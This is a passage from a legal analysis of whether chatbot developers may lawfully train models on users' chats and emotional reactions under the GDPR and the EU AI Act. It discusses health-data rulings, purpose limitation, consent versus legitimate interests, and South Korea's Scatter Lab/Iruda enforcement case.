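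The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) extended this reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued. The Court held that the customer's name, delivery address and order details were health data because they link a person to a medicine and its uses. This applied even though the customer might have been buying for someone else, since a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer is enough. It also applied whether or not the conclusion was correct or the seller wanted to learn about the customer's health.

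A company that trains on the panic-attack conversation therefore can't defend itself by saying that it only wanted to know whether the reply was good, or that the woman may have misdiagnosed herself.

It is less clear how far the reasoning goes. After the 2022 ruling, *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, raised the question of where its limits were. Irritability can be a symptom of depression, and software might find signs of illness in almost anyone's messages. But both rulings involved a concrete fact, a partner's name or a medicine, that revealed the sensitive information fairly directly. A single angry word doesn't support a similarly direct inference. A company that records someone's mood every night for six months is much closer to holding health data, especially if it has software that can interpret the pattern.

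One person's sensitive chats can cause other people's chats to be treated as sensitive too. The EDPB cites a judgment against Meta in which the Court required companies to treat a whole mixed dataset as sensitive if they cannot process its parts separately. A developer that wants to train on harmless complaints about charts and code therefore has to separate them from conversations about illness. Filters like those of Peng and colleagues would not do this because they did not screen for health information.

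For a chatbot company, the obvious exception to the ban on processing sensitive data is explicit consent. Developers would like a more lenient rule for sensitive data included in a training set by accident, and a proposed amendment to the GDPR would create one. For now, the closest guidance is the EDPB's draft on web scraping, the automated copying of text from websites. It builds on a 2019 judgment in which the Court applied the ban to search engine operators only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

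The draft allows a developer to use this reasoning if four conditions hold. The developer's activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The sensitive data must be incidental and remain despite efforts to avoid it. The developer must find it difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data remains. The developer must also take measures to keep the data from spreading, including filtering before collection, deleting any it finds afterwards, testing whether anyone can extract it from the model, and monitoring the model's output.

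The draft does not cover an organisation's own data, which would include a company's chat logs. The argument would apply poorly to chat logs anyway, because a search engine indexes pages that other people have published, while a chatbot company invites people to write to it and knows that many will mention their health. A classifier like Anthropic's, which detects signs of suicide or self-harm, misses most health information, but its existence makes it harder to argue that a company cannot recognise any. The EDPB's list of measures is still a sensible minimum for a company that trains on chats.

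### Typed words, typing rhythm, voice and webcam

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images, that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. An introductory recital lists anger, sadness and satisfaction among its examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness.

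The same outburst can therefore fall inside or outside these rules depending on how the software detects it.

| Signal | What the software analyses | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The meaning of the words | No |
| Typing rhythm | Speed, pauses and pressure on the keys | Yes, if it infers an emotion |
| Voice | Pitch, pace and volume | Yes, if it infers an emotion, but not if it only reads a transcript |
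| Webcam | Facial expression or gaze | Yes, if it infers an emotion |

Satisfaction counts as an emotion, so a system that used a webcam to judge whether people were satisfied with a reply could be covered too. Chang and colleagues used gaze and mouse data to predict which replies workers preferred. Preference is not quite the same as satisfaction, but a company that put such a system into a product would have trouble arguing that the difference exempts it.

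The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and it applies even when the person consents. Its wording does not include the word "biometric", but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit it to emotions inferred from biometric data. Under the guidelines, this includes the way someone types but not the text they write. An employer could not let a coding assistant listen for frustration in its programmers' voices to improve the model, but the ban would not stop the assistant's developer from inferring the same frustration from what they type.

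Outside work and school, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses such a system has had to inform the people exposed to it. The Act also classifies these systems as high-risk, which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The other main delay listed in IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* concerns the watermarking of AI-generated content, so the ban and the duty to inform apply now.

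The amendments also widened the permission to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems. This permission would not cover training a chatbot to give replies people like better.

These rules neither add to nor reduce the protection of typed reactions. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The two laws also treat biometric data differently. A voice recording that a company analyses only for mood is biometric data under the AI Act, but Article 9 of the GDPR lists biometric data as a special category only when it is processed to identify someone uniquely. The recording could still fall into another special category, for example if the speaker describes an illness or her speech reveals one.

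### Hard cases

Suppose a programmer types "ugh, wrong again" after the chatbot's code fails for the third time. If the company stores the message under his account, it is personal data, because it is his opinion and the company can identify him. It reveals nothing about his health. Even if he is at work, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace does not apply, because the software has only his words and no biometric data. If the company kept only those three words, they would be anonymous. But the reaction is useful only together with the failed code, and code often contains names, email addresses and the employer's internal project titles.

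The panic-attack message is health data under any reading of the Court's rulings. A developer most wants the complaint that follows it, which does not mention health, but training uses the two together. Even if the company deletes the user's description of her attacks, a record that pairs advice about panic attacks with the label "rejected" still reveals why she was writing.

Another user writes, "My flatmate Tom has just found out he has MS, and you gave me a list of bullet points." Her annoyance is her own personal data, while the diagnosis is Tom's. The CJEU held in the pharmacy case that the ban applies whether the information concerns the user of the platform or anyone else. Tom is probably identifiable, because the company knows who the user is and she has said he lives with her. Better consent screens cannot solve this problem, because the user can agree to training on her own reaction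 but cannot give explicit consent on behalf of Tom, who may never have used the chatbot. The company would have to remove what she wrote about him or leave the conversation out of the training data.

A large count of frustrated users is the easiest case, because a record that 41,000 people complained last week reveals nothing about any one of them. Totals for a small group can reveal what each member thinks. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which a manager sees only totals, but everyone on the team has answered and nobody has given a score above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that each of them is critical. Comparing two totals can also reveal one person's reaction. Suppose an employer's dashboard shows that four of the six people on a team were frustrated with the chatbot, and another report covers the same week without the newest member and shows three of five. The employer can then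 work out that the newest member was frustrated.

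## Whether training is compatible with the purpose of the chat

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

A chatbot company can name training as one of its purposes before the woman with panic attacks types anything. Any dispute is then about whether it described that purpose precisely enough. If the company decides later to use her chat for training, it must show that training is compatible with the original purpose, unless she consents or a specific law allows the new use.

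Suppose a user writes in March and the company adds training to its privacy policy in September. The new policy covers her October chats but not the March one. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says in *AI system development* (2026) that a provider must test whether a reuse is compatible with the original purpose if it did not foresee the reuse and tell people about it, unless it has their consent or a law permits the reuse.

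### When "improving our models" is specific enough

In Opinion 03/2013, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, said that purposes like "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too general unless the controller adds more detail. The opinion interprets the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the rule on purposes has changed little and regulators still cite the opinion.

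For general-purpose AI, the CNIL rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad a purpose. The developer has to name the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and what it will technically be able to do. As good practice, the CNIL also suggests describing the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions the developer has ruled out, and the conditions of use. In *AI and GDPR* (2025), it accepts that a developer who cannot foresee every application may describe the type of system and illustrate its main functions.

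The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, divides purposes more finely. Its *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) describes a language model that learns from public text, then learns from old recruitment files to screen CVs, and finally helps a personnel department. The institution must define and assess each of these three purposes separately. On this view, answering the woman and training on her answer are separate purposes even if one company does both with the same model. The guidance applies only to EU institutions, not to chatbot companies.

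*Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) applies a similar division to private companies in the sales sector. Funta and Kohlenz argue that training, validating and applying a model are legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. They also doubt that "machine learning" can count as a purpose, because it is a technique, and customers learn little from the term about what will happen to their data.

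A privacy notice could describe training on the woman's chat in at least three ways:

- "To improve our services." This is too vague by the Working Party's standard as well as the CNIL's.
- "To train the language model behind this chatbot to answer questions and write text and code." This names a type of system and its functions, so it would probably satisfy the CNIL.
- "To train that model on how you react to its replies, including complaints and signs of frustration." This also tells her that the company may treat her anger as a judgement of the advice.

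The CNIL's criteria mainly describe the system the developer is building. A company could meet them with the second wording and still surprise the woman. The third wording is better for emotional reactions, because people can foresee that a company might learn from their questions without guessing that it also learns from their temper. The company still needs a legal basis for the training, which a clear description does not provide by itself.

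### What the compatibility test compares

If the company did not name training as a purpose in time, Funta and Kohlenz recommend first asking whether the new purpose really differs from the old one, and then whether the two are compatible. For example, moving chats to a faster server changes how a company processes them but not its purpose, whereas training on them usually has a different purpose from answering the people who wrote them.

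Article 6(4) of the GDPR then lists five factors the company must consider: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The list is not exhaustive and has no scoring system. The table applies these factors to the three uses of the woman's message.

| Factor | Shaping the next reply | Detecting a crisis | Training the model |
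|---|---|---|---|
| Link | It is the help she asked for | Close, since it concerns her safety | Indirect, since later users benefit most |
| Context | She expects the chatbot to use what she wrote | She may expect it if the company explains it | She wrote in private and may not know about it |
| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data and an inference about suicide risk | Health data and a label for her reaction |
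| Consequences | A better or worse reply | A banner with helplines, perhaps a false alarm | Long storage, possible access by staff, a small risk of memorisation |
| Safeguards | Security and deletion | A narrow classifier with limited output | Removing IDs, filtering, a way to refuse |

Using her message to generate the next reply serves the purpose for which she wrote it, so the company does not need the compatibility test there. Crisis detection should pass the test if flagging a message only displays a banner. It would be much harder to defend if the company kept a list of flagged users and sold it to insurers, because that use would be less closely linked to the purpose of the chat and the consequences for users would be more serious.

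Training is the disputed case, and developers' best comparison is the CJEU's 2022 *Digi* judgment (C-77/21). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. It kept the copy after the repairs, and an ethical hacker later accessed it. The Court found a concrete link between the customers' contracts and testing for errors, because errors could harm the service customers had paid for. It also found that such testing did not depart from what customers could reasonably expect. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian court, but held that a company may not keep such a copy longer than the testing and repairs require.

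A chatbot developer could argue that a bad reply is a fault too, and that training repairs it. This argument is fairly convincing when code fails three times in a row, but weaker for the panic-attack chat. Digi's tests served the customers whose data it copied, whereas training changes the product for everyone. Digi could delete the database afterwards, but a developer cannot easily remove one conversation's influence from a finished model. *Digi* also did not appear to involve sensitive data.

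The main guidance on AI models, Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), does not settle whether training is compatible with the purpose of the chat. The EDPB adopted it at the request of the Irish regulator, which had asked, among other things, when a model counts as anonymous. The woman's case depends on the compatibility of purposes and on special category data, and the EDPB excluded both from the opinion, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes.

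### Where reasonable assessors would disagree

Two careful people could apply the five factors to the same training programme and reach opposite results.

They might disagree about the link because they define the original purpose differently. If the woman's purpose was to use a chatbot, improving it is closely related. If her purpose was to get through a panic attack that night, training does nothing for her. The link also weakens as the trained model becomes less like the product she used, so improving the same chatbot is easier to justify than building a companion app or a tool for call centres.

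Context depends partly on facts a company could investigate, such as how many users know that it trains on chats. A lenient assessor would give weight to a clear notice and a visible setting, while a stricter one would object that people in distress don't read notices and that the chatbot's conversational manner encourages them to write things they would not put in a feedback form.

Both assessors should agree that health data counts against training, but they may disagree about how much, because Article 6(4) mentions special category data without making it decisive. Compatibility can also differ between messages in one dataset. For example, training on a complaint about an unlabelled chart could be compatible even if training on the panic-attack chat is not.

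The consequences for the woman seem small, because her message changes the model's parameters only slightly and nobody uses it to make a decision about her. A stricter assessor would also consider the years of storage, the staff who may read the chat, and the possibility that the model reproduces her story. If many reactions like hers teach the chatbot to stop recommending doctors, later users could be harmed. The factor may not cover that harm, because Article 6(4) refers to consequences for the people whose data the company processes.

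The Working Party's 2013 opinion accepted that additional safeguards could in principle compensate for a change of purpose. A lenient assessor would therefore give credit for removing user IDs, filtering out health details and letting people refuse in advance. These safeguards reduce the risk to the woman, but they do not bring training any closer to what she asked for.

Training is probably compatible with the purpose of the chat in the unlabelled chart example if the company gave clear notice. It is probably not compatible in the panic-attack chat, where the user had no notice before she wrote, because the sensitive data and the private setting outweigh the indirect link between the chat and training. But the company makes the first assessment itself. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) criticises the test for this reason and calls its criteria somewhat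 insubstantial and arbitrary. A regulator can overrule the company, but usually long after the training has finished.

### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis

If the company passes the test, Recital 50, an introductory paragraph that helps to interpret the GDPR, suggests that the company needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed it to collect the data. Under the old directive, however, the Working Party required both compatibility and a legal basis for the new use.

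Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research, published in April 2026, a controller that reuses data for research must still make sure that the original legal basis suits the new use, according to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research*.

The difference matters if the company answered the woman on the basis of its contract with her. That basis covers only what is necessary to provide the service. The chatbot can reply to her without training on her message, so the basis does not cover training. On a literal reading of recital 50, the company could still rely on the contract. On the EDPB's reading, it would need consent or legitimate interests, and relying on legitimate interests requires weighing its interest against hers.

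The EDPB's position makes more sense because a company could otherwise use a lenient compatibility assessment to avoid the limits of the legal basis it chose. Even if the new use is compatible, the company needs a separate exception to the ban on processing health data, and it must inform people before the new use begins.

### Whether alignment training is scientific research

A developer could avoid the five-factor test by describing its training as research. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. Recital 159 gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work.

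According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026), the draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) cover academic, public-sector and commercial research, including research that relies on AI. The EDPB proposes six indicative factors for deciding whether an activity is scientific research. Pearl Cohen reports that an activity meeting all six can be presumed to be research, while a controller whose activity misses one must justify calling it research. The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026.

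Alignment training could count as either research or product development. Peng and colleagues tested whether reactions in public chat logs could train a reward model, and described their method so that others could examine it, which is research by any sensible definition. By contrast, a developer that trains a production model on users' recent complaints, releases it and publishes nothing is mainly trying to improve its product, even if it uses careful statistics and runs experiments.

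Meta's work on heart reactions falls between research and product development. Han and colleagues asked a general question, compared versions of a live chatbot on randomly assigned users, and published the results, including unwelcome ones. They also changed a commercial product. The research presumption could reasonably cover the experiment and the training it required, but it is a much less convincing basis for retraining the chatbot on hearts every week after the question has been answered.

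Nearly every large software company compares versions of its product and measures the outcome. If that were enough to qualify for the exemption, it would cover most of what these companies do with users' data, and purpose limitation would hardly restrict them. This is a reason to keep the line even though developers might object that it discourages useful work, since the same pipeline can improve a product and reveal how models become sycophantic.

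A company that qualifies must still address the legal basis and the ban on processing health data. The presumption covers only research, so it does not give the company general permission to use the same chats for other purposes.

### How Scatter Lab turned private messages into a chatbot

The best-documented dispute over this kind of reuse comes from South Korea, whose data protection law is the Personal Information Protection Act. Users of Scatter Lab's two apps, Text At and Science of Love, submitted their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk so that the apps could analyse their relationships. Scatter Lab then used these conversations to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

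Scatter Lab trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda selected its replies. A user could therefore receive a sentence that a woman had sent to someone close to her.

In January 2021, users complained that Iruda made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Some also reported that phone numbers and addresses had appeared in its replies. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard the database and the model once the investigations ended, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Users who were preparing to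 sue feared losing their evidence and asked for the databases to be preserved, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

On 28 April 2021, the Commission found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), or roughly 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages it had used. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the total consisted of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million.

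Scatter Lab cited its privacy policies, which listed "new service development" among the purposes of collection. The Commission held that users had not agreed to the use of their messages for Iruda by logging in to the apps. They could not have foreseen that use from the phrase, so the company had gone beyond the purpose of collection. Jo also lists violations that had little to do with purpose. Scatter Lab collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and failed to destroy the data of members who had left.

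The company had also posted AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships. Scatter Lab had pseudonymised the material, but the Commission found that it still included information that could identify someone.

The Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed about the decision and that the debate had been unusually intense.

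On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court reached a similar result, ruling for the users who had sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. It also rejected the arguments that Scatter Lab had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (about $73 to $290). Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

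Even the lowest award is almost 600 times the regulator's penalty per person. If all 600,000 people had sued and been awarded that amount, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won.

The Scatter Lab case is a strong warning against vague purposes, but it differs from ordinary chatbot training. The company moved messages from one service to an unrelated one and let the new product repeat them word for word. Training a chatbot on users' reactions to that same chatbot is more closely related to the purpose of the chat, and the company doesn't normally intend the model to reproduce anyone's messages.

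Korean regulators now treat that closer case more leniently. *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* ("Does AI training on personal data always require consent?"), a column from the law firm DLG (Bang, 2026), describes the Commission's 2026 guide to privacy policies. The guide gives improving a company's own AI service with users' conversations as an example of "additional use", which may not need consent.

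The company has to consider how training relates to the original purpose, whether people could foresee it, whether it unfairly harms their interests, and what safeguards the company has. These criteria overlap heavily with the GDPR's. The column suggests that a company could support its case by explaining the training inside the service, letting users refuse, and filtering out details such as phone and account numbers.

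From 9 March 2027, a wider exemption will allow companies to develop AI with lawfully collected data beyond the original purpose, but only with the Commission's approval. The company must show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough, that the project has a public or social benefit or protects someone's interests, and that the risk of unfair harm is markedly low. A company in Scatter Lab's position would therefore have to convince the regulator before training. In 2021, the regulator examined Scatter Lab's chatbot after hundreds of thousands of people had already used it.

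### Purpose limits on the trained model

Scatter Lab promised to discard its model as well as its database. A company that keeps a model could use it in ways that the people whose data trained it never expected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider such reuse one of the most severe loopholes in current regulation, and they propose to close it by applying purpose limits to models.

Their main example is a hospital that asks psychiatric patients for voice recordings and medical records to improve diagnosis. Researchers use these to train an anonymous model that predicts depression or anxiety from a voice. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone to apply for cover. Data that patients agreed to provide for medicine is now helping an insurer turn people away.

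The GDPR applies when the hospital collects the recordings and again when the insurer analyses a caller. It does not restrict the sale of the model in between, because an anonymous model is not personal data. Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* explains that, under Opinion 28/2024, the GDPR does not apply to operating a model if the operator can show that doing so involves no personal data. In that case, unlawful training should not affect the model's later use.

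Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. If a model had a high risk of harmful reuse, its developer would also have to register it with a supervisory authority.

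Their argument rests partly on trust, since volunteers may stop giving data to hospitals if insurers can benefit from it. It also rests on the interests of people who never gave any data. A model trained on data from a few thousand patients can be used to guess the mental health of anyone whose voice is on record, which may be unfair to those people even if the patients consented.

The same could happen with chat reactions. A developer might train a small model to recognise when people are close to giving up, so that its chatbot can respond more helpfully. A debt collector could use that model to decide when to press a customer harder. Neither the customer nor the people whose reactions were used to train the model would have a say in this.

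One objection is that the rules would stifle innovation, because useful discoveries often come from unplanned uses of data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that people share data more willingly if they can trust that its purpose won't change. That is plausible for hospitals that depend on volunteers, but less convincing for chatbots, which people would use anyway.

General-purpose models are a harder case. A chatbot's training data may include a web page about gardening, a physics forum and a million private chats, each written for a different reason. Taken literally, the first rule would permit hardly any use of such a model. If the law instead accepted "providing a general assistant" as the purpose, the debt collector could also call its product an assistant, and the limit would exclude very little.

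Critics can also point out that existing law applies when somebody uses a model on a person. An insurer that analyses a caller's voice for signs of depression processes her health data, so it needs an exception to the ban on processing such data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that applicants often consent because they will not get insurance otherwise, and that people rarely take such cases to court. Their answer is partly convincing, but it may be a reason to restrict forced consent and enforce the GDPR better. Those measures would also apply to insurers that build their models from scratch.

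The proposal works best for narrow models whose function is sensitive, such as one that detects distress or predicts which replies a distressed person will accept. A regulator could define the purpose of such a model fairly precisely and require its developer to restrict use to that purpose in every sales or licensing contract. Enforcement would become much harder if the developer published the model's parameters, since anyone could then copy the model and run it privately.

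## Consent or legitimate interests as the legal basis

A company that wants to train on users' reactions has two realistic legal bases. It can ask for consent or rely on legitimate interests, which means telling users about the training and letting them object. The choice matters most for people who never open the settings, because the company can train on their chats under legitimate interests but not under consent.

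The GDPR does not rank its legal bases, as the EDPB points out in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company may therefore choose a basis that does not require the user's consent, if it meets the conditions of that basis.

### What makes consent valid

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The person must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it, and the company must be able to prove that she consented.

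Consent is freely given only if a user can refuse without losing out. If a company required users to agree to training before they could chat, a click from someone having a panic attack would be very weak evidence of free consent. The company's market position also matters. *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned Facebook's practice of linking users' accounts to data from Meta's other services and from outside websites. The CJEU held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users agreed freely.

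For consent to be specific, consent to training must be separate from consent to other things, such as advertising. For it to be informed, the woman must know who will use her chat and for what. Silence, pre-ticked boxes and merely continuing to use the chatbot do not count as unambiguous consent.

A thumbs-down is a harder case because the user knowingly judges a reply but may not know that Anthropic then stores the whole conversation, or that OpenAI may train on all of it. Her click could count as consent to such storage or training only if the company explained it next to the button.

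Withdrawing consent is poorly suited to AI training because it stops the company from using a user's chat again but does not make earlier training unlawful or remove the chat's influence from a finished model. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the English version of recommendations from June 2025, suggests leaving a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it when people would struggle to exercise their rights over a model. The CNIL also suggests retraining models periodically.

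If a chat reveals something about a user's health, the company needs her explicit consent, unless another exception in Article 9 applies. Explicit consent means that she agrees in an express statement, for example by ticking an empty box beside the words "I agree that the company may use what I write about my health to train its models". A switch labelled "Help improve our models" might be enough for complaints about code if the explanation is clear, but it doesn't mention health.

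Another exception covers sensitive data that people have manifestly made public. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that typing something into a website or pressing a "Like" button makes the data public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people. A private chat clearly doesn't meet that test, even if the user reacts with a heart or thumbs-down.

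The company might also argue that training is part of its contract with the user. The Court accepts this basis only for processing that is objectively indispensable, meaning that the company could not provide the main service it promised without that processing. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* reports that the EDPB had consistently taken the same view. Training on the woman's message does not meet that standard.

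### The company's interest

A company can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the user's interests do not override it.

The EDPB treats an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. It gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. The CNIL also lists improving a product's performance, and accepts that a purely commercial interest can qualify. Most chatbot companies would meet this condition.

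The CNIL gives a precisely described interest more weight in the balancing than a broad one such as "providing new services to its users". "Teaching the chatbot to notice when it has ignored something the user said" would count for more than "improving engagement". In the Meta case, the CJEU also required the company to have told users which interest it was pursuing, so an explanation that exists only in an internal file is not enough.

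The company also has to justify this training specifically. Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes how the EDPB's ChatGPT task force treated training on users' prompts separately from the earlier collection of training data. Under that approach, an assessment OpenAI wrote for web pages would not cover training on the panic-attack chat.

### Whether less intrusive data would do

Under the CNIL's recommendations, processing is necessary only if it can achieve the interest and there is no less intrusive way to do so. On the second condition, the CJEU asked whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less.

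To show that training is necessary for a legitimate interest, a company must show that it serves that interest and that no less intrusive method would do so. Companies tend to concentrate on the second requirement, but training on emotional reactions can fail the first. Complaints about code pass easily, since Cursor's developers used them to cut the number of dissatisfied follow-ups. Complaints about unwelcome advice can fail. If a company says its interest is better health advice, and its reward model learns from angry users to penalize advice to see a doctor, the training works against that interest. The company would have to show that it can tell a mistaken reply from an unwelcome one.

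The company would then have to explain why other data would not work. The CNIL recommends synthetic (artificially generated) data where this does not make the model worse, but warns that such data is not always anonymous. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB also suggests that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything. The company could also pay people to judge invented conversations about panic attacks, or train only on the reactions of users who had explicitly agreed.

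Developers can reply that none of these alternatives works as well as data from real chats. This is a serious argument, and the Court's words "just as effectively" seem to favour it. But it depends on evidence, which a company can produce by training one version of the model with the sensitive chats and one without them, then comparing the two.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are poor. Training on every reaction lowers this to 8%, and training on all except those from chats that mention health lowers it to 8.1%. Taken literally, the second method is slightly less effective. But the CJEU also required that a company process data only as far as strictly necessary, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider whether the amount of data is proportionate. An improvement of 0.1 percentage points would be a poor reason to keep thousands of accounts of illness. If the second method lowered the rate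 only to 9.9%, the company would have a real case on necessity, though it would still need an exception for the health data.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues give little support for the larger difference, but neither involved people in distress, so the question remains open. The company must show that it needs the data.

### What a distressed user would expect

The last condition weighs the company's interest against the user's. The CNIL counts benefits to other people in the company's favour, and a chatbot that handles panic attacks better would benefit many. It weighs these benefits against the sensitivity of the data, the vulnerability of the people concerned, and risks such as memorisation or a leak. It considers personalised autocomplete in a text editor low-risk. Emotional reactions in chats range from corrections with similarly low risk ("no, the other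 column") to much more sensitive accounts of personal distress.

Both regulators then consider what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB's factors include whether the data was public, the relationship between the person and the company, the nature of the service and the context in which the company collected the data. What the company told people also counts, but the CNIL treats it as only one indicator, so a use does not become expected just because a privacy policy mentions it.

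One of the CNIL's examples closely resembles the panic-attack chat. An online coaching platform wants to fine-tune a chatbot on its clients' conversations with other people. The CNIL concludes that clients expect confidentiality, given how sensitive these conversations can be, and cannot reasonably expect the platform to train on them, so the platform needs their consent.

A developer could distinguish the woman's chat from this example because she knew she was writing to an AI system, which the CNIL lists as relevant. Someone who uses a chatbot every day also has more reason than a coach's client to suspect that it learns from users. But the CNIL based its conclusion on the confidentiality and sensitivity of what people write. Those concerns are just as strong in her case, and people may even tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a coach.

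The Meta judgment supports the same conclusion. The CJEU accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the interests of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing, its effect on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay* (2023) explains that the ruling made targeted advertising harder to justify. An important difference from chatbot training is that Meta was tracking people across other websites, whereas a chatbot company uses messages that people sent to it.

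Safeguards can tip the balance if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The CNIL suggests pseudonymising data soon after collection, removing rare examples that a model might memorise, and offering a simple checkbox that lets people refuse before training starts, without any effect on their service. It accepts legitimate interests for a shop that improves its self-checkout system with customers' data, if the shop makes customers hard to re-identify, informs them and lets them object easily.

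The programmer who typed "ugh, wrong again" is in a similar position to the shop's customers. If the company tells him clearly about the training, lets him refuse and filters out names and passwords, legitimate interests should be enough. In the panic-attack chat, the balance probably favours the woman even with these safeguards, for much the same reasons as in the compatibility test. Legitimate interests is also not among the exceptions to the ban on processing health data, so the company would need one of those exceptions even if the balance were in its favour.

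### Where developers and campaigners disagree

The industry's general position is that legitimate interests is often the most appropriate basis for AI training, as the think tank CIPL (2025) argues in a paper on the experience of companies' data protection officers. Applied to users' reactions, the developers' argument has five premises:

1. Improving a chatbot is a lawful interest, and users share in the benefit. Campaigners can accept this.
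2. Real reactions teach a model things that ratings, paid workers and synthetic data do not. Campaigners can accept this for some tasks, but they reject it as a reason to take everything.
3. If companies had to ask, too few people would agree, or the wrong mix of people. Campaigners reject this.
4. With IDs removed, filters in place and a way to refuse, training has little effect on any one person. Campaigners reject this, because the company still stores and reads private material.
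5. Users who have received a notice can expect the training. Campaigners reject this too.

The campaigners' argument starts from the user's rights. Its best-known advocate is Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind the group noyb. In noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement on the proposed change to the GDPR, he objects that the profits of AI companies would typically outweigh Europeans' right to privacy. A fuller version of the argument would run:

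1. Data protection is a fundamental right, and a company's profit should not normally override it. Developers accept the first half, but reject the second as a general rule, since the law lets commercial interests count.
2. People typed their messages to get help or to talk, and did not expect to train anything. Developers reject this for users who had clear notice.
3. A right to object protects only people who know about it and act in time. Developers reject the conclusion that this makes it inadequate, and propose better notices and simpler settings.
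4. A chatbot company can put a question on the screen, so it has no excuse for not asking. Developers accept that they can ask, but deny that the answers would leave them with usable data.

Much of the dispute is about whether asking for consent would make the data unusable. The CNIL notes that developers often find it difficult to obtain consent on a large scale or when they collect data indirectly. The difficulty of indirect collection explains why developers who copy millions of web pages do not ask each writer, but it does not apply to a company whose users log in to an account and read its messages every day. That company has to argue that too few people, or an unrepresentative group, would consent.

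The campaigners' second premise is their weakest because it treats all chats alike. Someone who reports a missing axis label to a chatbot may well assume, and even hope, that the company will learn from the report.

### What courts and regulators have decided

European regulators have published extensive guidance on AI training but almost no binding decisions. Two cases come closest to addressing the choice between consent and legitimate interests, but neither settles it for chats.

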